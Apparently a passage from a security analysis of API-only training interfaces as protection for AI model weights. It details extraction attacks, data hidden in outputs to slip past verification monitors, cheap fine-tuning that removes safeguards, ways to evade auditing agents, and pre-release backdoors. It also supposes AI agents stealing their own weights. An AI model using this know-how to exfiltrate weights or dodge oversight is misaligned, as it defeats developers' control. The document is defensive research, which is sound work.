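The restriction cuts the yearly risk of insider theft by more than four-fifths. But it does not affect other thieves, such as hackers who break into the company's storage directly. If they add an independent 10% chance of theft, the restriction lowers the total risk from 45% to 16%. That is still a large absolute improvement, but it leaves the risk at about a third of its old level instead of less than a fifth.

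The example's starting risk is probably too high. If three companies had each faced a 39% yearly risk for three years, the chance of no thefts would be only about 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed theft, so either insiders steal weights much less often than the example assumes or some thefts have remained secret.

A lower rate of insider theft makes the other routes more important. If readers and interface users are both ten times less likely to steal, the restriction reduces insider theft from about 5% a year to 0.7%, an even larger proportional cut. But with the same 10% from other routes, the total falls only from 14% to 11%. The more trustworthy a company's researchers already are, the more the restriction's value depends on premise 5.

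The factor of a twentieth, which represents premise 3, is also a guess. If interface users were half as likely to steal the weights as people with read access, the yearly risk of insider theft in the original example would be 24% after the restriction, not 7%. If interface users could not steal the weights at all, it would be 5%.

The formula also treats every person's behaviour as independent, which is often wrong. A flaw in the training server could help many interface users steal the weights at once. If one copy of an AI model working as an agent would steal the weights in a certain situation, other copies probably would too, so a thousand copies should not count as a thousand separate people.

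### When a recruiter targets the remaining readers

The calculation also assumes that the 50 remaining readers are no more likely to steal than before. That is plausible for employees acting on their own initiative. But a foreign state or criminal group looking for someone to bribe or blackmail would have little reason to approach people who cannot read the weights, and could concentrate on those who still can.

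Suppose that half of each reader's original 0.1% yearly risk came from recruitment and half from their own initiative. After the restriction, the recruiter ignores the interface users and targets only the 50 readers. If this makes recruitment ten times as likely for each reader, their yearly risk rises to about 0.55%. Each interface user now poses only the 0.0025% risk of acting on their own initiative. The yearly chance of insider theft is then 25%.

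| Arrangement | Insider theft in a year | With the unrelated 10% route |
|---|---|---|
| 500 readers | 39% | 45% |
| 50 readers and 450 interface users | 7% | 16% |
| The same, with a recruiter targeting the 50 | 25% | 32% |

If recruitment were the only cause of insider theft and the recruiter could redirect all its effort to the remaining readers without loss, the restriction would not reduce the risk of theft. Each of the 50 readers would have a 1% chance of stealing the weights, and the total chance of theft would again be 39%.

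That extreme case is too pessimistic, because a recruiter also needs to find someone who will agree. Suppose one employee in 200 would accept a bribe or give in to a threat. A group of 500 has a 92% chance of containing at least one, while a group of 50 has only a 22% chance, so even a determined recruiter may find nobody in the smaller group. The recruiter also has to discover who has read access, and RAND's rule that permissions must expire and be renewed would make that list change over time.

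A company can also watch 50 people more closely than 500. Screening them extensively every six months, as RAND recommends, would take a tenth of the effort. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on cases in which employees were convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of them, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Closer attention to the people who still have read access might catch some recruited thieves in time, though the report recorded no such warning in most cases.

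## Copying a model through the interface

Everything a training interface returns depends on the weights, so every reply gives a researcher with API-only access a little information about them. Premise 3 is that these replies do not add up to a copy of the weights and that users cannot make the server send them one. The worked example used a guess that an interface user is one-twentieth as likely to steal the weights as someone who can read them directly. Attack research provides no measured figure to replace that guess, but it does show which parts of an interface leak information and how fast.

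### Calculating the last layer from answers

Model extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers to queries. The experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of this and other AI-specific attacks was highly uncertain. The best evidence from commercial language models is in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted one layer from OpenAI models with OpenAI's permission.

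Their attack exploits the last step of the model's calculation. By that point the model has condensed the prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden vector g. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score:

z = Wg

A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h, called the hidden size. Llama 3 70B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden size of 8,192, so each answer contains 128,256 scores that depend on only 8,192 numbers.

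If h is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens, each answer is a list of five scores that mixes the same two columns of W. Once an attacker has two independent answers, any third is a mixture of them. The hidden size is the largest number of independent answers an attacker can collect. On an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues found that the number of independent answers rose with each query and levelled off at 2,048.

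The same answers reveal W up to a linear transformation. The attacker obtains WG, where G is an unknown matrix with h rows and h columns. The answers alone cannot settle what G is, because a model with last layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹g would give exactly the same scores:

(WG)(G⁻¹g) = Wg

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose, a feature meant for steering the model's output. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push different tokens into the top five, a few at a time, until they had scores for every token. OpenAI confirmed that the hidden sizes they found were correct.

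| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are estimates because the researchers chose not to extract those layers. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to forbid users from combining the bias with logprobs, which would raise the cost about tenfold. Hiding logprobs altogether would not have been enough, because their best method still recovered each score in about four queries with the bias alone.

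The attack works only on the last layer because only that layer is a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers contain non-linear functions, so the model's outputs are not simple linear combinations of their weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to those layers. In Llama 3 70B, the last layer holds about 1.05 billion weights (8,192 × 128,256), or 1.5% of the total. A thief who had it would still lack the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden vector, which do nearly all the computation.

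### Attempts to go further

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates the cost of removing much of the uncertainty about G. Most language models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which places all hidden vectors on a sphere. The last layer stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with h dimensions. An attacker who works out the shape of the ellipse learns the stretch and the rotation.

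This takes about h²/2 answers, where the original attack needed about h. For a hidden size of 8,192, that is 33.6 million. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and more than $16 million for a hypothetical 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting the ellipse is harder still, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of h, so doubling the hidden size multiplies it by 64. The method worked on a model with a million weights. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolated from small cases that a typical 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors, though they warned that this is only a rough estimate.

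An insider may not have to pay for queries, so the prices that deter outside customers offer little protection within a company. The computing time is a better barrier. A faster algorithm could reduce it, but the insider would still get only one layer of the model.

Theoretical work on the other layers has not produced a practical attack. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) examines how queries could reveal the weights of attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. It studies a simplified setting and says the work has no immediate implications. Researchers have also proved that extraction can be efficient for certain models if the attacker sees the probability of every possible token. But commercial APIs typically return probabilities for only the top 5 or 20 tokens, as *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API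 Access* (2026) notes.

Attackers can copy much more of a model when they can see inside it. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) recovered the directions of inner-layer weights in small image classifiers, with an average alignment above 0.91 on a scale where 1 is exact. They assumed an attacker who could feed chosen numbers into one block within the model and read its output. The attack took 8,193 queries at their models' width of 64. The number of queries grows with the square of the width, so a width of 8,192 would require about 134 million per block. Rounding the outputs or adding noise to them initially made the recovery less accurate, but the attack regained most of its accuracy after the researchers adjusted it.

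An attacker who can see the inputs and outputs of a linear layer can solve for its weights. Each input x and its output y satisfy y = Wx, so an attacker with outputs for as many independent inputs as the layer is wide can determine every weight in W. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a method for running models without exposing their weights. The method shuffles the intermediate values to hide them, and the attack realigns them.

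A company designing an interface can therefore treat logprobs and activations differently. Logprobs have so far revealed at most one layer, but a command that freely returned activations could reveal many. Tinker does not return activations, although some researchers need them. RAND's proposed forward function would fall between Tinker and direct access to an inner block.

### What training adds to querying

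A training interface reveals more about the model than the APIs that Carlini and colleagues attacked. Tinker's `forward_backward` returns a logprob for every target token, and the user chooses the targets, so a user can learn the probability of any token after any prompt without a bias setting. The defences that OpenAI and Google added for their customers would not help, because researchers need these logprobs for ordinary training. A company should assume that anyone with API-only access can find the hidden size and the last layer up to a linear transformation. The loss is small, since many of the company's researchers will know the hidden size anyway.

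The adapter is a less familiar source of leakage. Suppose an input x enters a layer, and δ is the error signal that comes back to it from the layers above. The gradient for the adapter's matrix B is then:

δ(Ax)ᵀ

Both x and δ depend on the secret weights. During training, the adapter accumulates traces of the model's activations, compressed by the narrow matrix A, and anyone who downloads the adapter gets them. The traces are heavily blurred because each update combines many tokens and the AdamW optimizer rescales the result. But they come from inside the model, and attacks on inner layers would need information from there.

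No published attack recovers the secret weights of a large model from adapters or gradients alone. The nearest result, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), shows how to reconstruct an original model from several fine-tuned versions of it. Each version has weights W + BA, with the same W but a different B and A, and the attack looks for the one W that differs from all of them by a small correction. The attacker needs the complete weights of each version, which a company does not provide if it never exports merged models.

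*VeilTune* (2026) demonstrates a leak in the opposite direction, in arrangements where one party owns the training data and another wants to keep the trained adapter secret. Under every arrangement tested, the data owner could build a close copy of the adapter from values revealed during training. In one case the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The base model was public, so no base weights were stolen, and a Tinker user is entitled to the adapter anyway. The result is still a warning to designers, because the security proofs of these arrangements allowed those values to be revealed, so the attack did not contradict them.

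*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, also treats training access mainly as a way to change a model's behaviour. It lists removing safety training and implanting behaviour as the typical aims of users who upload fine-tuning data, and extracting the model as an aim of users who only send queries.

The lack of successful attacks on adapters is less reassuring because few people have tried. Services like Tinker train open models, so attackers have had no reason to reconstruct the weights. Few outsiders have been able to test such a detailed training interface on a secret model, which is a reason to keep adapters on the server for now.

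### How much data a full copy would take

There is a limit on copying that doesn't depend on how clever the attack is. The 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most about 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is about 131,000. Sending the whole model as tokens would therefore take:

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 17 ≈ 9.4 × 10¹¹ tokens

At RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, generating almost a trillion tokens would cost less than $5 million. That is cheap compared with training a model, so the expense wouldn't protect the weights from a well-funded thief. A server that hasn't been tampered with doesn't write weights into its answers, which protects them better. Almost a trillion tokens would be enough to copy the model only if something on the server encoded the weights in them, and encoding 17 bits in each token would turn the text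 into gibberish.

A training interface weakens this limit because it returns more than text. Suppose it sends the 20 most likely alternatives for each token, using 17 bits to identify each alternative and 32 bits for its logprob. That is 980 bits per token, so a compromised server could send 2 terabytes in about 16 billion tokens. Adapter downloads are larger still, and about 20,000 files the size of Tinker's 102-megabyte example would be enough. A company that relies on output limits should count every kind of output, round logprobs to fewer digits where research allows, and restrict downloads.

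The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each user or only to the service as a whole. The training step in the earlier example uses a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each. The server returns a million tokens and two sets of a million logprobs, or about 12 megabytes at four bytes per number. A researcher who runs 100 such steps a day receives 1.2 gigabytes, and at that rate one account would need more than four and a half years to receive the model's 2 terabytes. But 500 researchers working at the same pace would receive 600 gigabytes a day between them, enough for the whole model in less than four days. A cap on each account would therefore slow a lone insider a great deal, but a cap on total traffic that leaves room for everyone's work would hardly slow a thief who could spread the weights across all the accounts.

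Companies have begun to use such limits. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was restricting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, reasoning that the weights are so large that stealing them through a narrow connection would be slow. RAND recommends that limits be enforced by hardware at SL4, so that an attacker who took over the server's software could not switch them off. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, possibly because, as the calculation above shows, a limit can protect a small research service well but be almost useless for a busy public one.

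### Checking the server's answers

An attacker who takes over a server can hide data in answers that look normal. At many points in a text, several next words are equally plausible, and the choice between them can encode a bit of the stolen file. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to catch this. A model uses random numbers to pick each token, and a starting number called a seed determines those random numbers. A second, trusted server can process the same prompt with the same seed and check that it would have picked the same tokens.

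The two servers won't always agree even when both are honest, because small rounding differences can change a close choice. An attacker can hide data in these disagreements. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much could be hidden this way on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On one 30-billion-weight model, their check reduced the hidden data to under 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the time needed to steal the weights rose from about a day to more than 200 days.

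In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that the earlier rule for classifying tokens worked badly as an alarm. They set it to go off at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. It missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed, and it raised a false alarm on every stream of honest answers in the same test. Depending on the model, between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one disagreement.

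Their replacement combines evidence from multiple responses. It first measures how often honest servers disagree and how close the choice was each time. It then keeps a running score that rises when disagreements become more frequent than this baseline, especially where the choice was not close. Across four models, it detected all the simulated attacks by someone without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

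Attackers who knew the seed did better because they could limit their changes to the closest choices. The new method always caught them at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it had not caught them after 250 responses at 0.030 bits per token. Stealing 2 terabytes at the second rate would take more than 500 trillion tokens. A 256-bit password or encryption key would take only about 8,400, so an attacker could still leak a secret that gives access to the weights, even if leaking the weights themselves would be too slow.

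Both studies checked generated text. A training interface also returns losses, logprobs and sometimes adapters, and a compromised server could hide data in any of them. Checking those would mean repeating the training steps, which takes a relatively large amount of compute. A trusted server can check a finished text faster than the original server wrote it, because it can process all the tokens at once. Training already processes tokens this way, so repeating a step would be no faster than running it the first time. A company could check a random sample of steps, but neither study tested this. Rinberg and colleagues also exclude the case where a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

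### Copying abilities instead of weights

In distillation, the copier collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them, which transfers abilities without copying any weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) treats distillation as a separate method from recovering parameters. The distilled model may be worse than the original, and the copier has to supply a model and the computing power to train it. But the developer can't recall a distilled model, just as it can't recall stolen weights.

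Distillation takes far less data than the full copy in the volume calculation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. At an assumed thousand tokens per exchange, that is 16 billion tokens, about a sixtieth of the amount needed to send a trillion-weight model as text. The companies did this as outside customers and didn't need read access to the weights.

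Restricting read access does little against an insider who wants to copy a model through its interface. Researchers routinely generate millions of answers to score or train on, so volume alone is not suspicious. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in such an attack can look plausible and that evidence builds up only over many requests. A training interface at least puts those requests in one log. Returning fewer logprobs may not help much either. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* evaluates copied skill separately from copied probabilities, because a copy that matches the original's probabilities less closely does not always learn less from it.

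### Breaking into the server

Exploiting a flaw in the server is a far more promising way to get the weights themselves than calculating them from the model's answers. One break-in could give the attacker the complete files, whereas the best published extraction attack recovers one layer.

RAND's Nevo told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that machine-learning infrastructure was "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software, and blamed the pace of the industry. He said that usually nobody audits the built-in software of AI chips, and that common training programs rely on enormous collections of outside code. Some of these programs come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments.

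An attacker can use that outside code against a company without approaching its servers directly. Nevo's example was the attack on the software supplier SolarWinds, which began in 2019. The attackers tampered with SolarWinds updates that about 18,000 organisations installed, then picked more than 200 of those organisations for closer attention. Nevo said the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. A training server that installs updates from dozens of projects is exposed to the same kind of attack through each one.

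Researchers have since found serious flaws in software that AI companies use to run models. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server that together could let an outsider without an account take control of it. Wiz listed model theft among the possible consequences, and Nvidia issued a fix. That November another security company, Oligo, reported that several popular, competing programs for running models shared a dangerous weakness because developers had copied code from one project to another.

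These flaws weaken Shlegeris's judgement that the servers behind a training interface are much easier to defend than researchers' machines, but they do not overturn it, because a thief using a researcher's machine with read access to the weights needs no flaw at all. On a well-maintained server, the thief has to find a flaw before the company does, exploit it without setting off an alarm, and then move terabytes past the output limits. The attempt is also harder to pass off as an innocent mistake. But a company that put a simple interface in front of a standard collection of research software would lose much of this advantage.

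AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since Shlegeris made his claim in October 2025, which changes the comparison. Many machine-learning researchers are not skilled hackers, which was a reason to think few of them could break into a server. An AI system can now supply some of the missing skill, and staff at an AI company may have a stronger model than the public does, with fewer safeguards. An insider that is itself an AI agent may not need any help, so the worked example's factor of a twentieth looks too favourable for such agents.

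Defenders can use the same systems to search the code behind the interface's commands for flaws before every release. It is unclear whether the systems will help defenders more than attackers, and the answer will probably depend on how quickly each company fixes the flaws it finds.

### A precedent from banking

Banks have long used hardware security modules, which work much like API-only access. These tamper-resistant devices store secret keys and use them on request without revealing them. For example, a bank's computer can use the device to check a customer's PIN but cannot request the key used for the check.

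From 2001 onwards, Mike Bond, Ross Anderson and colleagues at the University of Cambridge showed that this protection could fail even if nobody opened the device or broke its encryption. Each command was safe when used as its designers intended, but an insider could extract a secret by combining permitted commands or giving them unexpected inputs.

In 2003, Bond and Piotr Zieliński published an attack on the command for checking PINs. The command accepted a small conversion table from whoever called it, because banks had different ways of turning the device's internal result into decimal digits. An insider could learn which digits the PIN contained by altering the table and seeing whether a guess still passed. Finding a four-digit PIN took 15 guesses on average, instead of the 5,000 the designers had intended.

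Like the bias setting in OpenAI's API, the conversion table was a convenience for legitimate users that turned a safe command into a way of measuring something secret. RAND's example of a function that returns the weight at a given position is a cruder version of the same mistake. A company that adds a command to its training interface should therefore check what someone could learn by calling it a million times with strange inputs, alone and together with every other command. This check gets harder as the number of commands grows, and researchers will keep asking for more. Tinker's experimental command for uploading loss functions would need this check.

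The size of the weights makes the comparison less alarming. A command that leaks one bit per call would give away a 128-bit key in 128 calls, but it would take 16 trillion calls to leak 2 terabytes of weights. A small leak that would compromise a bank's key can therefore be almost harmless to a model, as long as it stays small and does not expose the passwords and keys that guard the weights.

RAND called for developing similar hardware for AI, which would hold the weights securely and offer an interface for running the model. At SL4, RAND would also require specialised hardware for every external interface. A device that only runs a model could have very few commands, but a fine-tuning device would need more, to accept training data, update an adapter and save the results. Its designers would have to check each of those commands for the kind of leak that Bond and Anderson found.

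## Misusing a model without copying it

An insider with API-only access can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then ask it for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Premise 4 is that the company can see and stop this kind of misuse.

The fine-tuning API helps most with detecting misuse. Unlike a private script, it gives the company a log of every training batch and answer, under the account that made the request. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and cut off the attacker, but can do neither once the attacker has the weights. They don't measure how often providers succeed.

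The log would also record an insider's repeated attempts to find an input that fools a monitoring model. The company can make such attempts even harder by leaving the monitor off the list of models researchers may query.

But the company has to review the log quickly, because an insider who has read the instructions for a weapon still knows them after the company closes the account. If 500 researchers each run 100 of the training steps in the earlier example every day, they generate 50 billion tokens a day, far more than people can read. At RAND's figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens, an AI model could process all of them for less than $250,000 a day, and a smaller model could do a first pass for much less.

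### How little training removes a safeguard

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that customers could remove a model's safeguards through a commercial fine-tuning service. The researchers used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. They then tested it on 330 other harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Before training, 1.8% of the answers got the highest score. After training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, 88.8% did. Training on a hundred examples raised the figure to 91.8%.

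OpenAI's checks did not stop these runs, although a better check was available. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the hundred examples for harm, and it gave all of them the highest score. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used 340 training examples to remove safety protections from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They tested it on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original model gave harmful answers to 4 of them (6.8%), and the retrained model to 56 (94.9%). Retraining hardly reduced the model's general abilities, with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling from 82.0% to 81.3%. The researchers estimated that the process would cost under $245. They worked with OpenAI, which then began to filter some harmful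 training inputs, but the filter still let their examples through when they published the paper.

The filters soon improved. In December 2023, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* reported that OpenAI's filter blocked openly harmful datasets for GPT-4. But other datasets passed, and training on them raised the model's average harm score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

These models are now obsolete, but safeguards have remained easy to remove. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that they could be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples. Qi and colleagues suggested that this is because safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model.

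Users can weaken safeguards by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of answers with the highest harm score rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A reviewer who finds weakened safeguards therefore can't assume the researcher intended to weaken them.

### What public fine-tuning services check

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Anthropic began offering fine-tuning in 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, which was not its most capable model, while OpenAI's service accepted GPT-4.1 in 2025. Thinking Machines' Tinker now offers much larger models, but their weights are public, so an attacker with enough hardware can remove the safeguards without using the service.

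Providers usually filter the training data, test the finished model on harmful requests, and screen its answers when customers use it. Some may also intervene during training, for example by mixing in examples of refusals. When Qi and colleagues added a hundred safety examples to their hundred harmful ones, the share of answers with the highest harm score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%.

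*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that layers of checks can catch openly harmful data, but it also describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past four layers. Attackers can make harmful training data look harmless to reviewers, and *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that filters caught substantially less of the data when it was disguised this way. A company therefore has to examine the trained model as well as the data.

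### Auditing a training run

Egler and colleagues built an AI agent that audits a finished training run before anyone uses the resulting model. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions and a set of tools. It could read the training data, question both the original and the trained model, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt the test to whatever it suspected. This mattered because some of the models misbehaved only when a request came in the form the attacker intended, and many of these looked fairly safe on the standard test. At the end of each audit, the agent gave the run a risk score from 0 to 10.

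The researchers tried the agent on eight harmful training runs, all of which had passed OpenAI's checks, and on five harmless ones. The agent audited each run 20 times. With all its tools and the alarm set at a score of 9, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of harmful runs and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once. With fewer tools, it did worse:

| What the agent could use | Harmful runs flagged, with at most 1% false alarms |
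|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| The standard test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The agent did best when it could form a suspicion from the training data and then check it by testing the model. A training interface lets the company do both, because the data pass through its service and the trained model stays on its servers.

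The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so 1% means a single false alarm. When the agent could not run code, it flagged 4.2% of harmful runs with false alarms limited to 1%, but 59.5% with a 5% limit. A few high scores for harmless models can evidently change the result a great deal. Some of those scores were also partly justified, because harmless training had weakened the models' safeguards and the agent noticed.

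A single audit that used only the data and questions to the models caught 5.6% of harmful runs. When another agent reviewed ten such audits of the same run before giving a final score, it caught 49.4% with no false alarms.

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. Suppose a company audits 1,000 training runs a week and one is malicious. At the rates for the full set of tools, it would get about ten false alarms and have a 56% chance of catching the malicious run. A security team could investigate 11 alarms a week, but it would have to keep taking them seriously after months of false alarms.

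An insider who needs several malicious runs faces worse odds. If each audit had an independent 56.2% chance of catching them, the chance of catching at least one of three runs would be:

1 − 0.438³ ≈ 92%

However, the audits would not be independent, because some attacks were much harder to detect than others, and an insider who found one that the agent usually missed could use it again. Egler and colleagues concluded that attackers could still often evade the agent.

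In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to behave in various known ways. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that could be added to any of these copies to make it describe the behaviour it had learned. An auditor can add the same adapter to a newly trained model and ask what is unusual about it.

They tested the adapter on nine models covertly trained to comply with harmful requests, a kind of training absent from the 600 copies. A program condensed each model's answers into five guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 57.8% of attempts, and the method identified seven of the nine models at least once. The 57.8% can't be compared with the auditing agent's 56.2% because the adapter's test had no false-alarm rate. In a separate test, two models trained to hide their abilities reported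 something of the kind in 33.0% of their responses when using the adapter. Models with other faults made the same claim in 15.8% of theirs, so false alarms could be common.

The method would suit a company with a training interface, because the company would need to train the introspection adapter only once for each original model and could then add it to every model that researchers trained from that original. The adapter may also work better on larger models. In tests on one family of models, its accuracy rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% at 14 billion.

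Combining such methods may help less than hoped. In tests on *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden faults for testing auditing tools, tools that find accurate evidence when used alone often failed to improve an agent's results. The agent may not use the tool enough or may draw the wrong conclusion from the evidence.

### Why a company's own researchers are harder to screen

A public service can treat an attempt to remove safeguards as a violation of its terms, but inside an AI company the same attempt may be part of an employee's job. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company to test whether its audits would catch them. The work on introspection adapters also required hundreds of models with known faults. A filter that blocked all harmful training data would stop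 much of the research on detecting harmful training.

These projects add to the false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 weekly runs deliberately weaken a model's safeguards for approved research, and the auditing agent flags them at the same rate as attacks. They would add 28 false alarms a week, for a total of about 38. The company also can't mix safety examples into these runs, because that would spoil the experiments.

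Some insiders don't need to fine-tune a model to misuse it. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the public versions' safeguards, to measure what the models can do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* describes a trial in which Anthropic used such a version of its Mythos Preview model to test how much AI helps people with virology. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* (July 2026) warns that a malicious insider could use an unrestricted model to organise a massive cyberattack. Anyone allowed to query one can ask it for dangerous help without triggering an audit of training runs. The company would have to review the questions and answers to catch this, and limit who can query these versions.

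Researchers also have more control over training than customers of a typical public service do. Defences that change the training process, such as those in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Antibody* (2026), assume that the provider controls that process and the user supplies only the data. With Tinker's custom losses, the user's machine sets how strongly training encourages or discourages each token. In reinforcement learning, the program that scores the answers also stays on the user's machine. The company's log should therefore include the numbers sent with each token, because the text alone doesn't show whether training made an answer more or less likely. Even then, a reviewer would see which answers the researcher rewarded but not why. The company could ask researchers to file their scoring programs with the project, but it would have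 to check that they used those programs.

The auditing agent also relied on conditions that often don't hold inside a company. It examined finished runs of supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions between training steps, so there is no natural pause for an audit before the researcher uses it. The company could audit saved checkpoints every few hours, but an insider might already have the answers they wanted. Egler and colleagues also assumed that the model was harmless before training. If a researcher starts from a helpful-only version, comparing the model before and after training reveals little, because there were few safeguards to remove.

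### Known users and approved projects

Unlike a public service, a company knows who its researchers are and what they are supposed to be working on, so a reviewer can check whether a training run fits an approved project instead of judging it from the data alone. For example, a run that weakens safeguards is expected in a project on sabotage but suspicious in one on translation. Checking runs against projects would let reviewers in the example above set aside most of the 28 alarms from approved research and concentrate on the other ten or so.

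Misuse is harder to detect when it resembles an insider's approved work. A researcher who tests whether models can help make biological weapons, for example, can explain questions about those weapons as part of the job. For this kind of work, a company could require a second person to approve each run, or keep the models in a separate system with closer monitoring. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies tell regulators whether sensitive operations need several people's authorisation and whether they check usage logs for unusual patterns. It also recommends that they report how many people can query models, fine-tune them and read their weights, with a separate count for versions with reduced safeguards.

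The threat of punishment makes imperfect detection more useful inside a company. A customer who loses an account may be able to open another under a false name, but an employee with a 56% chance of being caught risks a job, a career and possibly prosecution, and can't easily try again. The threat is weaker for a spy who can leave the country, and it may not affect an AI agent at all. When an intruder uses a stolen account, the log contains the wrong person's name.

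The company can also restrict what researchers may do without blocking their work. Few projects need a model that has its full abilities in biology and cyberattacks and has also been trained not to refuse requests. Requiring separate permission for helpful-only versions would at least keep most API users away from the easiest route to misuse.

Premise 4 is therefore only partly true. An interface lets a company record misuse that a private script would hide, and auditors can recognise many known attacks. But Redwood Research's doubt about whether anyone can reliably prevent or detect covert harmful training still stands. The best measured detection rates are only slightly above 50%, and they come from tests on models without the complications of a company's own research.

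### Tampering with a model before release

An insider might also alter a model just before the company releases it, for instance so that it drops its safeguards when it receives a secret phrase. The company would then distribute the fault to all its customers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists several ways to sabotage a model during development, including corrupting the training code, the data, the tests, or the AI systems that score its answers.

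People who can only send commands through a training interface can't directly edit or replace a checkpoint file. The interface can also record which model each checkpoint started from, which batches changed it and which accounts sent them. Before release, the company can use this record to check that the model came only from approved runs. If someone finds a fault later, investigators can trace the run that caused it and examine other work from the same account. However, the record has to cover every route to the weights, and engineers who can change files on the servers may be able to bypass it.

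The interface doesn't prevent poisoned data from entering an approved run. A saboteur could alter the stored dataset, or write the program that generates it, without using the interface. An AI agent that produces training data could do the same. The log would still record an honest researcher training the right model for an approved project on a dataset with the right name.

When a company approves a dataset, it can record the dataset's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, so the training server could check it before each run to detect any later alteration. This would not detect poison that was already in the data when the company approved it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes for a related purpose, to let customers check that a provider trained on the data they supplied.

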